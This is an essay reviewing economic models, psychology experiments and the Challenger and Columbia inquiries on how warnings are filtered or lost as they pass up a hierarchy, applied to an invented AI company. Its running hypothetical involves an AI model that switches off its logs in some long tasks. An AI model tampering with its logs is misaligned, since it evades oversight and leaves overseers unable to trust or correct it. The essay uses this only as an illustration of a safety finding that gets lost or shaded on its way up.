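Crawford and Sobel's adviser is informed from the start, but a real researcher may need a month to find the cause of a fault. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) asked how the right to decide affects people's willingness to do such work. They call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. A chief executive has formal authority over a release, but if he is too busy to study it and approves whatever the head of safety recommends, she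 has real authority.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate each choose how much effort to put into learning about possible projects. If the superior learns enough, he picks his own favourite, and the subordinate's work doesn't affect the choice. If only the subordinate learns enough, the superior approves her proposal because he might do worse by choosing for himself.

If the chief executive works out his own answer in 25% of cases, the head of safety's findings can determine the decision in the other 75%. If he does so in 75% of cases, her findings can determine the decision in only 25%, so an hour of investigation is worth a third as much to her and she does less of it.

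Leaders can still usefully check some things. Aghion and Tirole contrast their case with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, and closer monitoring improves behaviour. A chief executive could similarly check, without discouraging staff, that they ran every required test. He is more likely to do harm by routinely substituting his own judgement for theirs in open-ended research, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

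A superior may promise not to interfere and then break the promise once he knows enough to have a preference. Subordinates can believe the promise if he is overloaded, because they know he won't have time to overrule them all. In the model, it is therefore always best for a superior to have somewhat more subordinates than he can comfortably supervise.

Urgency has a similar effect, since a superior with little time is more likely to approve the proposal he is given. If strategy staff draft the release plan and safety staff only comment on it, a tight deadline would give the strategy staff more real authority.

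The same model explains why staff might keep early hints to themselves. A subordinate may know something that would help her superior investigate, but a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule her. Suppose she has a 60% chance of finding her preferred option herself. If his informed choice would give her, on average, 40% of that option's benefit, she does better to stay quiet. If it would give her 80%, she does better to help him. Formal authority at the top therefore discourages communication when aims differ widely, but can encourage it when they are similar.

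Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can reverse her decision only with great difficulty. An AI company could let its head of safety hold back a release and require the chief executive to explain himself to the board if he overrules her. She would know that he wouldn't overrule her over small disagreements, and he could still step in when the stakes were high.

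*Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015) changes Crawford and Sobel's model so that the adviser must pay for her information. She reports everything she learns, but she learns less than the adviser in the original model. In an AI company, an auditor who compared such an adviser's notes with the board's summary would find no omission, because she would never have run the experiment that could have produced the missing finding.

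The choice of what to study can also weaken the case for delegating decisions to experts. In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, an expert chooses how much to learn about his own ideal action and how much about the decision-maker's. If he controls the decision, he learns only about his own ideal. If he has to persuade the decision-maker, she will discount such one-sided information, so under some conditions he gathers information equally useful to both. In those cases, advice works better than delegation. A safety researcher who must convince the chief executive might measure how often a fault would affect customers as well as how dangerous it could become.

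### Reporting what the boss already believes

Staff can distort a report even if they and their manager want the same decision. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considered firms that cannot measure an employee's work objectively and must rely on a supervisor's judgement. The supervisor has his own opinion, and a report that agrees with it looks like careful work. An employee who can guess his opinion therefore gains by moving her report towards it.

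Suppose the researcher finds that a model switches off its logs in 15% of long tasks and knows her manager expects about 3%. If she gives the two figures equal weight, she reports 9%. Her manager may realise that staff adjust their reports this way, but he can't recover the 15% unless he also knows what figure she thought he expected. If he takes her report at face value, he treats his own opinion as independent evidence.

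The pressure to conform comes from the firm's attempt to make people work hard. Prendergast therefore concluded that a firm may do better without performance pay, accepting less effort in return for honesty. He also expected conformity to lead firms to centralise more decisions. Ewerhart and Schmitz disagreed that firms have to choose between effort and honesty, showing in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract, which they called an integrity contract, can get both. A company that bases bonuses on a manager's general impression at an annual review has no such contract, so their result gives little reason to expect that it will get both.

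Replacing the manager with someone more worried about safety would not solve this problem, because staff would shade their reports towards the new manager's worries. It might help to have someone with no prior opinion judge the researcher's work, or to not tell the researcher what the manager expects until she has recorded her result.

### When leaders gain by telling staff less

Leaders have a reason to withhold information even when they trust their subordinates and don't fear leaks. In *When should leaders share information with their subordinates?*, Blanes i Vidal and Möller (2007) found that leaders who share some of what they know with the people who will carry out a decision tend to make the decision those people want to see.

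Suppose a company can deal with the log tampering by retraining the model or by adding monitors. The chief executive has shared the test data with staff, who are 70% confident in retraining and 30% confident in monitors as a result. He also has confidential information from a customer, which leads him to put the chances at 45% for retraining and 55% for monitors. If staff work in proportion to their confidence, and success requires both the right choice and hard work, retraining has about a 32% chance of succeeding (0.45 × 0.70) and monitors about 17% (0.55 × 0.30). He therefore chooses retraining, although he thinks monitors are more likely to be the right method.

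Better shared data would make staff surer of their view and put more pressure on the decision-maker to follow it. Blanes i Vidal and Möller therefore concluded that better information can make an organisation less efficient, and that sharing is not always best. Their argument depends on the decision-maker having other information that he doesn't share. If he could tell staff what the customer said, they would have less reason to doubt the monitors.

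They also found that self-confident leaders resist this pressure more easily, and that sharing information restrains such leaders' autocratic tendencies. They recommend combining self-confidence with information sharing. If a confident chief executive tells his staff little, neither their enthusiasm nor their objections will hold him back. However, the model is about motivation, so it does not justify hiding a launch date from safety staff.

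### When a strict chain of command pays

Many organisations discourage staff from bypassing their manager. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2001) gives a reason this might be sensible. A manager who fears that an able subordinate will take his job may hire weak subordinates instead. If subordinates have no access to top management, he is protected and can hire able ones without that fear.

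In their model, a weak manager keeps his job if his team does well and nobody proves to the top that his subordinate is better than he is. Suppose his team succeeds 40% of the time with a strong subordinate and 30% of the time with a weak one. If no message can reach the top, he has a 40% chance of keeping his job with the strong subordinate, so he prefers her. If her evidence would get through half the time, that chance falls to 20%, so he prefers the weak subordinate. He prefers the weak subordinate whenever the strong one's evidence has more than a 25% chance of getting through.

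A fully open channel may therefore carry no bad news about managers, because weak managers have made sure their subordinates have none to send. Friebel and Raith found that a completely closed channel beats a completely open one if top management has no control over hiring, future performance matters no more than present performance, and openness has no other benefit. Otherwise, an open channel can be better. They also expected firms to be more open where managers earn little more than their subordinates, because those managers have less to lose.

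Some evidence from firms fits their account. They cite a survey of 305 firms, only 9% of which let subordinates formally appraise their managers, and management writers who warn that managers may retaliate for poor ratings. This shows that managers dislike being bypassed, but not that they hire worse people as a result.

The messages in the model concern who deserves a manager's job, whereas a safety researcher usually wants to report a danger. Such warnings are one of the "other benefits" that can make openness worthwhile. The two kinds of message can be hard to separate, though, because a report that an AI model tampers with its logs may also imply that a manager overlooked it. A company could reduce the threat by never promoting staff directly into their own manager's post, although Friebel and Raith note that the manager might still lose his job. Severance pay for managers and closer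 supervision of hiring would also help.

### Reputation and proof

The adviser in Crawford and Sobel's basic model speaks only once, but real researchers and executives deal with each other for years, so a researcher who exaggerates may lose credibility. Leaders can build reputations too, and Aghion and Tirole sketch how a patient superior might become known for overruling staff only on important matters. Reputation does less to discourage exaggeration about dangers that never materialise. If the company delays a launch and fixes the fault, nobody learns how much harm the fault would have done or whether the researcher exaggerated.

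Models of cheap talk also leave out evidence that can't be faked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts them with a line of work that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. A test log is closer to this kind of evidence than to cheap talk, and including such evidence in a model can change its conclusion completely.

Suppose a product manager wants to launch, and everyone knows that he has a test result showing tampering in 0%, 3%, 6%, 9% or 12% of tasks, each equally likely. If the chief executive took silence to mean the average, 6%, a manager with a result of 0% or 3% would show it. Silence would then mean 6%, 9% or 12%, with an average of 9%, so a manager with 6% would show his result too. The average would rise to 10.5%, and a manager with 9% would show his. Only a manager with 12% would stay silent, so the chief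 executive could infer that result from his silence.

This process, which economists call unravelling, works only if the chief executive knows that the test took place. Otherwise, a manager can hide a bad result by saying nothing, because the silence might mean that there was no test. A company could prevent this by listing its planned tests in advance and telling the chief executive which results are missing. Even then, a log proves only what the model did. The researcher can show that it tampered with its logs in 6 of 40 long tasks, but she can't prove her judgement about why it did so or whether a month's delay is worthwhile.

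Verifiable evidence doesn't remove every problem in these models, either. Friebel and Raith assume that subordinates can hide evidence but not forge it, and weak managers in their model respond by hiring people who will have no evidence to show. Most of Aghion and Tirole's results also hold whether or not the superior can verify what he hears, because the main problem in their model is that subordinates investigate too little.

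Aghion and Tirole mention that if some projects would harm an uninformed superior, he can refuse to approve any project until his subordinate shows him evidence that it is not one of them. A chief executive who followed this rule would not have to find the fault himself or wait for a warning. If nobody had spent the month needed to explain the log tampering, he would have no evidence that the model was safe, and he would not launch it.

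## Experiments and field studies of what subordinates pass up

The economic models assume that people work out what is in their interest and act on it. Since the 1950s, psychologists and management researchers have studied what people do when they have something to tell a superior. Some gave volunteers roles in an imaginary company, while others questioned employees or counted the proposals that managers sent to their superiors. None of the studies described here took place in an AI company. Most of the experiments covered a single hand-off of information, like the one between the invented researcher and her team lead.

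### How much survives one hand-off

In role-playing experiments from the 1970s, people who played subordinates told their superiors between half and three-quarters of what they knew. In *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment*, Barndt (1981) compared two sets of these experiments. Boyles and Wicker, at the Air Force Institute of Technology, had participants act out research and development projects. O'Reilly and Roberts had participants play managers in a personnel department. In both sets, independent judges had marked the important items of information beforehand.

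| Experiment | Share of all information passed up | Share of important information passed up |
|---|---|---|
| Boyles and Wicker, first | 54% | 63% |
| Boyles and Wicker, second | 65% | 77% |
| O'Reilly and Roberts | 73% | 72% |

Boyles and Wicker's participants favored important items. About 84% of what they sent was important, which implies that they passed on only about a third of the unimportant items. Even so, their supervisors missed 37% of the important items in one experiment and 23% in the other. O'Reilly and Roberts's participants hardly sorted by importance, since an important item was about as likely to get through as any other.

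If 72% of the important items were passed on at each of four hand-offs, 27% would reach the board. This is only a rough estimate, because none of these experiments passed information through four people, and a real manager might notice a gap and ask about it.

Barndt suggests a reason for poor sorting that is unrelated to motives. People on a project usually don't know all of it, so they can't tell what has just become important. This is his reasoning rather than a measured result, but it fits the invented researcher, who didn't know about the May launch.

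### Ambition and trust

Tullock and Downs expected ambitious subordinates to distort what they report. William Read tested this in 1962 on managers in industrial companies. He judged how accurately a manager communicated by whether the manager and his superior agreed about the problems the manager faced. The managers who most wanted promotion communicated less accurately.

Later results on ambition were mixed. Athanassiades found in 1973 that ambitious and insecure employees in two occupations distorted information more, and that those with more autonomy distorted it less. But Burchette and three colleagues studied four organisations in 1977 and concluded that ambition mattered little. O'Reilly reached the same conclusion in 1978, after studying deliberate distortion in the laboratory and in working organisations and finding only a weak link with ambition.

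In 1974, Roberts and O'Reilly compared three possible causes of poor upward communication: a subordinate's distrust of his superior, the superior's influence over the subordinate's career, and the subordinate's ambition. Distrust mattered most. Barndt reports that every study he reviewed that measured trust found a strong link between trusting a superior and reporting openly and accurately. A chief executive who worries about careerists on his staff may therefore be overlooking distrust, which matters more.

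O'Reilly found that even subordinates who trusted their superior were biased against passing on important but unfavourable information. Losing information selectively in this way misleads a leader more than losing it at random.

It is also hard to tell whether a subordinate reports openly because she trusts her manager, or trusts him because he reacted well when she reported openly. Experiments can help answer this. *Why Do Subordinates Lie To Their Superiors?* (Hubbell, 2000) cites Hubbell's earlier work, in which people in high-trust conditions composed more truthful messages, and two studies in which people with little trust in a superior withheld more. Hubbell counts withholding as deception, which would include a team lead dropping a figure from a summary.

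In a 1986 study she reviews, Fulk and Mani came close to measuring the closed information loop by examining both what superiors told subordinates and what subordinates told them. Subordinates communicated often with superiors who did the same, and distorted and withheld more when superiors withheld information. If the superiors' silence was the cause, shielding makes filtering worse, as Fox's theory predicts. But the same pattern could appear if superiors had stopped confiding in people who already reported badly. A loop requires both effects, and researchers would have to follow the same pairs over time to separate them.

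Burchette and colleagues found something similar from the subordinate's side. People trusted a superior more when they got more of their information from him, spent more time with him and thought his information was accurate. Hubbell's list of trustworthy behaviour, taken from other researchers, includes explaining decisions. In the invented company, the head of safety was told the launch date without the reason for it. An omission like that might reduce trust in a leader even if he meant no harm.

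Not every study found that a subordinate's relationship with a superior mattered. *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations*, a doctoral thesis, tested whether the quality of that relationship, or any of three personality traits, predicted people's inclination to distort negative reports. It found some weak correlations but no conclusive link. Perhaps military rules on reporting leave less room for personal feeling, but the thesis also used a new index of distortion, which may have missed a real effect.

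### Why people avoid giving bad news

The best-known finding in this field is the MUM effect, people's tendency to pass on good news more readily than bad. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named it in 1970, from the phrase "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages".

People have many obvious reasons to keep quiet about bad news. The recipient may be unpleasant or powerful, or may blame the messenger, rightly or wrongly. As The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains, Rosen and Tesser wanted to know whether people would still hesitate without any of these reasons. They designed an experiment in which the messenger had no history or working relationship with the recipient, no connection with the news, and no obvious reward or punishment to expect.

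In one experiment, each participant took a telephone message for another volunteer who had not yet arrived. The message was that the volunteer should ring home about some good news or, in other cases, some bad news. Participants usually passed on the request to ring, but they were more likely to add that the news was good than that it was bad. Volunteers with bad news therefore often got a true message without its most important part. A summary such as "Rare tampering with logs; monitoring in place" likewise leaves out the most important part.

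People can withhold bad news even from someone they will never meet. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card carried either good or bad news for the addressee, and the news was either important or trivial. Finders returned more of the cards with good news, but only when the news was important. The pattern held in every city except Madrid. If the same is true in companies, staff will be most likely to hold back bad findings when those findings are important.

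Researchers disagree about whether people withhold bad news because they want to avoid looking bad or because they dislike upsetting someone. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment with 309 people who had good or bad news to give to someone who contacted them in person, by text message or by email. They were more reluctant to give bad news than good, whichever way the recipient had contacted them. In contrast with earlier work, the results fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a concern for appearances. If that is right, a promise not to punish messengers will help only in part. A head of safety who likes the chief executive and knows how much he needs the next funding round has a reason to soften her report even if her job is secure.

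People may report bad news more accurately in writing. In *Straight Talk*, 117 participants gave someone posing as a student positive or negative information that affected him personally. They distorted the negative information less when they wrote by computer than when they spoke on the telephone or face to face. The experiment with 309 people measured reluctance rather than distortion, so the two results are compatible. A person may be just as slow to send bad news by email but more honest once she writes it. A company that wants the 15% figure reported accurately could therefore ask for findings in writing before anyone discusses them, though they might still be slow to arrive.

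These findings may not apply directly to safety staff. The invented researcher's job is to find faults, so a bad result is a success for her. The MUM effect may be weaker when she writes her note than when her team lead tells a product manager that his model has a problem. On the other hand, Rosen and Tesser deliberately removed the career risks and personal ties that most employees have, and these could make employees more reluctant than the participants were.

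### Do extra layers make managers pass up less?

Two bodies of theory make opposite predictions about whether extra layers of management lead a manager to send more cases up. In a 1986 model by the economists Sah and Stiglitz, a manager knows that his judgement is imperfect and that someone above him will check it. The more people there are to check, the more doubtful cases he can send up for them to decide. Psychologists expected managers to send up less, because extra layers give them more people to fear and more reason to think that nothing they send up will have any effect.

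*Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) tested both views at a European consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees. In 2006 the company invited all of them to submit ideas for improving its products and processes. Software assigned each idea to middle managers, who could reject it, keep it for their own local business, or send it to superiors who judged whether it was useful across the company. Submitters didn't know who had judged their ideas, so managers didn't need to worry about offending them.

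The analysis covers 9,765 ideas and 110 managers. The researchers measured hierarchy in each of the company's business units by counting the subdivisions at every level and giving higher levels more weight, so a unit with many bosses near the top scored as more hierarchical. They controlled for the length and type of the proposal, the manager's age and experience, and the size of the unit, among other factors. Managers in more hierarchical units sent fewer ideas up. One more manager at a unit's second-highest level was associated with roughly 10% fewer ideas sent up.

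The same managers also decided whether to keep ideas for local use, which only required them to consult colleagues of their own rank. Hierarchy made no difference to those decisions. Managers in the taller units were therefore less willing to send ideas to their superiors in particular, rather than more critical of ideas in general.

The study looked at thousands of ideas, but the company had only three main business units, so in effect it compared three hierarchies. The equation also included the size of each unit. Any other difference between the units, such as a more cautious tradition in one of them, could produce the same pattern. Reitzig and Maciejovsky argue against several alternative explanations, including differences in managers' rewards and in how expertise was distributed. They accept that they may have missed something, and that the 10% figure probably depends on the setting.

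They then tried to separate fear from loss of control in an experiment with 60 students, who played middle managers under one or two simulated superiors. In each round, a student saw ten ideas and a range for the quality of each. An idea was worth pursuing if its quality was at least 50 out of 100. The student had 180 units of money, enough to learn the exact quality of six ideas at 30 units each. She then chose which ideas to pass up to management. Everyone earned more if the organisation accepted good ideas and rejected bad ones.

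After 20 practice rounds, the students played 20 more under one of three sets of rules:

- One group carried on as before.
- Students in the second group lost 400 units if they passed up a bad idea. This stood for fear of a superior's criticism.
- The third group paid 200 units for every idea they passed up, good or bad. This stood for loss of control, because it represented the time that a manager spends answering his superiors' questions whatever the merit of the idea.

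When students faced no added cost, a second superior made no clear difference to how many ideas they submitted. When they risked a penalty for errors, a second superior reduced the number by about 0.1 per round, a small and only marginally significant effect. When they paid for every submission, the number fell by about two. Reitzig and Maciejovsky conclude that loss of control discourages people far more than fear does.

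The first superior's incentives explain much of the difference. He also had to pay to pass ideas on, so with another layer above him he had good reason to pass on none. A student would then gain nothing by paying 200 units to send him an idea. Similarly, a company employee who believes that her manager never passes anything on may not bother to speak up, even if she has nothing to fear from him.

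The comparison with fear is less convincing. The students lost small sums, whereas an employee who annoys her boss may lose a promotion or feel humiliated in front of colleagues. The second group could avoid the 400-unit penalty by checking their ideas, but the third group could avoid the 200-unit fee only by staying silent. A penalty of 1,000 units might have reversed the ranking. The fee also resembles paperwork more than a feeling of powerlessness.

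A pilot study with engineering and science students from a leading college partly supported Sah and Stiglitz. Under the basic rules, participants passed more ideas upward when there were more layers to check them. But even these students changed their behaviour once the researchers added the costs. In practice, the effort of reporting may matter as much as the number of managers. If every note about log tampering led to three meetings and a form, the invented researcher would send fewer notes and drop the uncertain ones first.

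Suggestions for packaging or shampoo are a poor substitute for safety warnings in one respect. A company that ignores a good idea loses some profit, but nobody blames the manager who rejected it. If a team lead suppresses a warning and the model then causes harm, investigators may examine what he did. That risk could make managers more willing to forward warnings than ideas, or it could make them prefer not to have warnings in writing.

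### What employees keep to themselves

Experiments can show that people withhold information, but not what they withhold at work. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees about problems they had felt unable to raise with their superiors. Most could remember at least one, and the reason they gave most often for staying silent was fear of being seen in a bad light, for example as troublemakers. Reitzig and Maciejovsky report that employees gave hierarchy as a reason in 20% of the cases, but object that the interviews can't separate hierarchy from other explanations. An employee who says the hierarchy kept her quiet may mean the number of managers above her, or one particular manager.

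Employees may stay silent even when their own boss has never punished anyone. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) attributes this to people's unspoken rules about speaking up, based on four studies. People believed, for instance, that they shouldn't raise a problem without solid data or a solution, shouldn't go over their boss's head, and shouldn't embarrass him in front of others. Employees who held such beliefs more strongly stayed silent more often, even after the researchers controlled for personality and the boss's behavior.

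The rule about solid data would suit a safety team particularly badly. Researchers learn to distrust small samples, and the invented researcher had only 40 long tasks and no explanation for what she saw. If she also believes that a good employee brings solutions, she may wait another month without any manager discouraging her from speaking, and by then the company has launched the model. A new chief executive who invites staff to bring him concerns may also hear none, because people still follow the rules they brought from earlier jobs.

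Detert and Treviño interviewed 89 people for *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (2010) and found that employees judged whether it was safe or worthwhile to speak up partly by the behaviour of leaders above their immediate boss. A researcher might trust her team lead and still keep quiet because she once saw the chief executive dismiss a colleague's objection.

Researchers often study these perceptions as psychological safety, the belief that one can ask a question, admit a mistake or raise a problem without suffering for it. A 2017 meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues combined results from 136 samples, covering more than 22,000 people, and found that people who felt safer shared more information and learned more from their work. This is much more evidence than any of the experiments provides. However, many of the underlying studies asked the same employees both how safe they felt and how they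 behaved. A cheerful person may rate both highly, and combining the studies doesn't remove that problem.

Employees need to feel safe speaking up, but they also need to think it is worthwhile. The students who paid for each submission had nothing to fear from their simulated superiors, but they sent fewer ideas when a second superior made the fee less worth paying. Staff who can speak freely without being punished may still conclude that what they say won't affect the decision.

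### Leaders who talk over people or prefer not to hear

In *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013), Tost, Gino and Larrick studied how leaders' sense of power affects what their teammates say. In three studies of teams working on shared tasks, they compared leaders they had prompted to feel powerful with leaders they had not. The leaders who felt powerful talked more. Their teammates saw them as less open and communicated less freely, and the teams performed worse. A reminder that everyone in the team had something to contribute largely removed the effect.

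These leaders used up the time in which others could have spoken, and teammates inferred that they didn't want to listen, although the leaders weren't trying to suppress anything. In the same way, a board that gives safety an hour could fail to hear the researcher's 15% figure if the chief executive spends 50 minutes explaining his own view of the risk. But the teams were temporary, and their leaders had known them for only minutes. After five years of working together, a chief executive may have learned when to be quiet, or his head of safety may have learned to interrupt him.

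*Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014) found a different cause in managers' self-doubt. In a field study, managers who doubted their ability to do the job asked employees for fewer suggestions and received fewer. An experiment then tested whether the doubt came first. Participants made to feel less capable as managers asked for less input, thought worse of an employee who spoke up, and made less use of what he said. They did so out of defensiveness, because a suggestion for improvement felt like criticism.

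Power and insecurity could therefore each reduce what a leader hears, and they need different remedies. A reminder that others know something useful might help an overconfident leader but make an insecure one feel worse. In the economic model, confident leaders resist pressure from their staff. Being sure of their ability can also make it easier for leaders to ask for criticism.

### From the laboratory to an AI company

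The evidence is strongest that findings can fail to reach decision-makers or reach them altered. Studies using different methods found that subordinates leave out important information and are especially reluctant to give bad news, though the postcard experiment did not find this reluctance in Madrid. Several studies also found links with trust, although the military thesis found no conclusive link between distortion and the quality of the relationship with a superior. The evidence for the effect of extra layers is more limited, coming largely from three units of one company and 60 students.

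The studies provide much less evidence on whether leaders disclose their plans. Fulk and Mani treated leaders' withholding as a possible influence on subordinates' reports, and none of the studies counted how often leaders hide pending decisions or which kinds they hide. The experiments on powerful and insecure leaders are the most relevant to whether staff have a say, but they concern suggestions within a team. A leader who listens carefully to such suggestions might still choose a launch date alone.

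Reitzig and Maciejovsky's students could earn between €10 and €25, and the other laboratory participants also had little at stake. A safety researcher may have shares worth a great deal of money, which would give her more to lose by being candid, but she may also have a standing offer from a rival company, which would reduce that risk. We can't infer from students' behaviour which of these would influence her more.

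Surveys have the opposite weakness. They reach people with real jobs, but those people can report only the omissions they noticed. The team lead who cut the 15% figure would probably tell an interviewer, sincerely, that he had never withheld a safety finding. To detect the omission, someone would have to compare the researcher's note with the team lead's summary. The judges in the 1970s experiments could make that kind of comparison because they had seen all the information beforehand.

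## Accident inquiries and company case studies

After a disaster, investigators can sometimes compare what an engineer wrote with what the engineer's superiors heard. NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and both inquiries traced warnings from one person to the next. A later study relies on interviews instead, but it covers a technology company, the phone maker Nokia, whose leaders misjudged their own software.

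### The night before the Challenger launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals failed to hold back hot gas.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, already distrusted those seals, which were rubber rings called O-rings. In January 1985 a shuttle had launched with its O-rings at 53°F, colder than on any earlier flight. Afterwards Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, saw jet-black grease between the rings, which meant gas had blown past the first one. Cold rubber is stiffer, and he compared relying on it to filling a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. The forecast for Challenger's launch was 26°F.

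NASA approved launches through four levels of management. Thiokol was at the bottom and reported to project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Those managers reported to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and he reported to Jesse Moore, who was in charge of space flight.

Thiokol and Marshall first discussed the cold by telephone at 5:45 on the evening before the launch. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, heard Thiokol recommend a delay and suggested telling Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, was on the same call but heard only some questions that needed looking into, so the two men understood Thiokol differently before either had passed anything on.

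A longer call began at 8:45. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. NASA's managers pressed Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he couldn't. When someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, Boisjoly answered that the leak in the cold had been much worse. A senior Marshall engineer said Thiokol's recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the shuttle might not fly until April under it.

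Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers agreed to recommend the launch. When they rejoined the call, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

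Lund later told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly. That night he had found himself trying to prove that the booster would fail, which he could not do.

| Official | What he heard before the launch | What he did not hear |
|---|---|---|
| Reinartz and Mulloy, at Marshall | The whole argument on the call | What Thiokol's engineers said during the break |
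| William Lucas, director of Marshall | At 7 pm, that Thiokol had a concern; at 5 am, that the two sides had settled it | That almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch |
| Aldrich, programme manager | At about 11:30 pm, that rough seas would delay recovery of the boosters | Anything about the O-rings |
| Moore, head of space flight | Nothing about the argument | That Thiokol had ever objected |

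Lucas also learned that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53°F, but he saw a signed fax from the company recommending the launch. He did not tell Aldrich or Moore, because he was outside the chain that approved launches and Reinartz had told him there was no longer an issue.

### Misconduct or routine

The Commission criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. It believed that the top officials would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

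The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first read the case in much the same way. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she was looking for an example of organisational misconduct, and the Commission's report seemed to describe managers who had ignored the rules. She changed her mind when she read the records in the National Archives. She told Times Higher Education that what she had taken for violations were "actions completely consistent with NASA rules".

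Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which people come to accept departures from their own standards as normal. When gas first damaged an O-ring, engineers studied the damage and made a repair. The shuttle came back safely, so they and their managers judged the risk acceptable. They then compared the next case of damage with the last one instead of with the original design. By the time of the Challenger launch, people at NASA saw O-ring erosion as routine. Vaughan told the Columbia inquiry that it had occurred on seven of nine flights in the year before Challenger, according to Spaceflight Now.

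Safe flights are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If erosion gives each flight a 5% chance of disaster, seven flights will still all return safely about 70% of the time. An engineer might start out thinking that the erosion is equally likely to be harmless or to carry this 5% risk. After seven safe returns, the engineer should still think there is about a 41% chance that it carries the risk.

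Vaughan also uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way division of labour, layers of hierarchy and rules hide information even when nobody intends to hide it. Mulloy's late-night call to Aldrich is an example. Mulloy rang about the ships that would recover the boosters, because a written guideline covered the weather in their area. He didn't mention the temperature of the O-rings, which no guideline covered, because he regarded it as a matter for his own level and his level had already settled it.

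Temperature readings from the launch pad went unreported in a similar way. On the morning of the launch, an inspection crew measured about 8°F near the lower end of the right-hand booster. The crew was checking for ice and had no rule about surface temperatures, so it did not report the reading.

Aldrich had also lacked earlier chances to learn of the problem. A formal restriction on launches had been in force since July 1985 because of the O-rings, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the restriction or the waivers. The booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it sent no anomaly reports about it to higher management. Marshall also used money that did not pass through Aldrich's office to buy hardware for testing new joints.

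If the Commission was right, a rule requiring Mulloy to report the dispute could have saved the crew. Lucas testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known how many engineers opposed it, and the launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F. But they testified after seven people had died, when any other answer would have made them look responsible. Even with such a rule, on Vaughan's account, Aldrich might have heard that erosion was an acceptable risk and approved the launch.

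However, Lovingood, who worked at Marshall under the same rules, wanted to tell Aldrich within minutes of the first call. Aldrich also testified that the programme required managers to bring critical problems to him. Marshall's managers could follow the rules and stay silent only because they had decided that this problem wasn't critical.

### Columbia and the missing photographs

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam roughly two feet long broke off the fuel tank and hit the underside of the left wing, according to a NASA case study (2013). Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth 16 days later, killing the seven astronauts aboard.

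Engineers saw the strike on film the day after the launch, but no camera had recorded the damage, so they wanted a military satellite or telescope to photograph the shuttle's wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) counted three separate requests for images and listed other occasions when someone raised the subject and nothing happened.

| Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened |
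|---|---|---|
| The head of the group that studied launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager | Hale agreed to look into it, but the shuttle programme decided against seeking images |
| Engineers assessing the debris, informally | Lambert Austin, another manager | They never got a direct answer |
| The same engineers, formally, through their co-chair Rodney Rocha | Paul Shack, in the engineering directorate | Managers treated the request as an engineering wish, not an operational need |
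| Barbara Conte, after talking to Rocha | The flight director for launch and re-entry | He checked with a colleague and told her no |
| Michael Card, a safety manager at headquarters | Two senior officials | One did nothing, and the other allowed images only if they did not interfere with other work |

The programme's refusal to seek images was partly a reply to an earlier request from the film group, but when Rocha's team heard of it, they thought managers had rejected their own request. The engineers had sent that request through their own department's chain of command, outside the shuttle programme, because mission managers had given them no direction and they felt more comfortable with their own superiors.

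Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, gave a different account. Spaceflight Now reported that she said no formal request had ever reached her and lower-level staff were free to disagree. According to The New York Times (2003), she had heard that someone might want images and spent much of 22 January asking who it was. She asked in the room where Rocha worked but learned nothing there. Rocha later said he regretted not speaking up at a meeting she led.

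Ham's account suggests that a leader can look for a concern and still miss it. The Board thought managers should have asked whether the photographs were needed instead of who was requesting them. Some engineers told investigators they had feared ridicule if they contradicted the general view that the shuttle was safe. An engineer with that fear has little reason to answer when a senior manager asks who made a request.

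Managers also did not explain to the engineers why they had decided against images, so the engineers could not tell whether managers had rejected their argument or never heard it. Secrecy rules made this worse. Hale had a Top Secret clearance, but nobody in the flight's operational chain of command had the clearance needed to understand what military imaging could do.

The engineers also weakened their own warning. They estimated the damage with Crater, a mathematical tool designed for much smaller debris. It predicted that the foam would gouge deeper than the heat-resistant tiles were thick. The team assumed that Crater overestimated the depth and that the tiles' dense inner layer would stop the foam, but had no tests of such a large piece to support this. The analyst was new to the tool, and nobody brought in the company's experienced specialists from another office.

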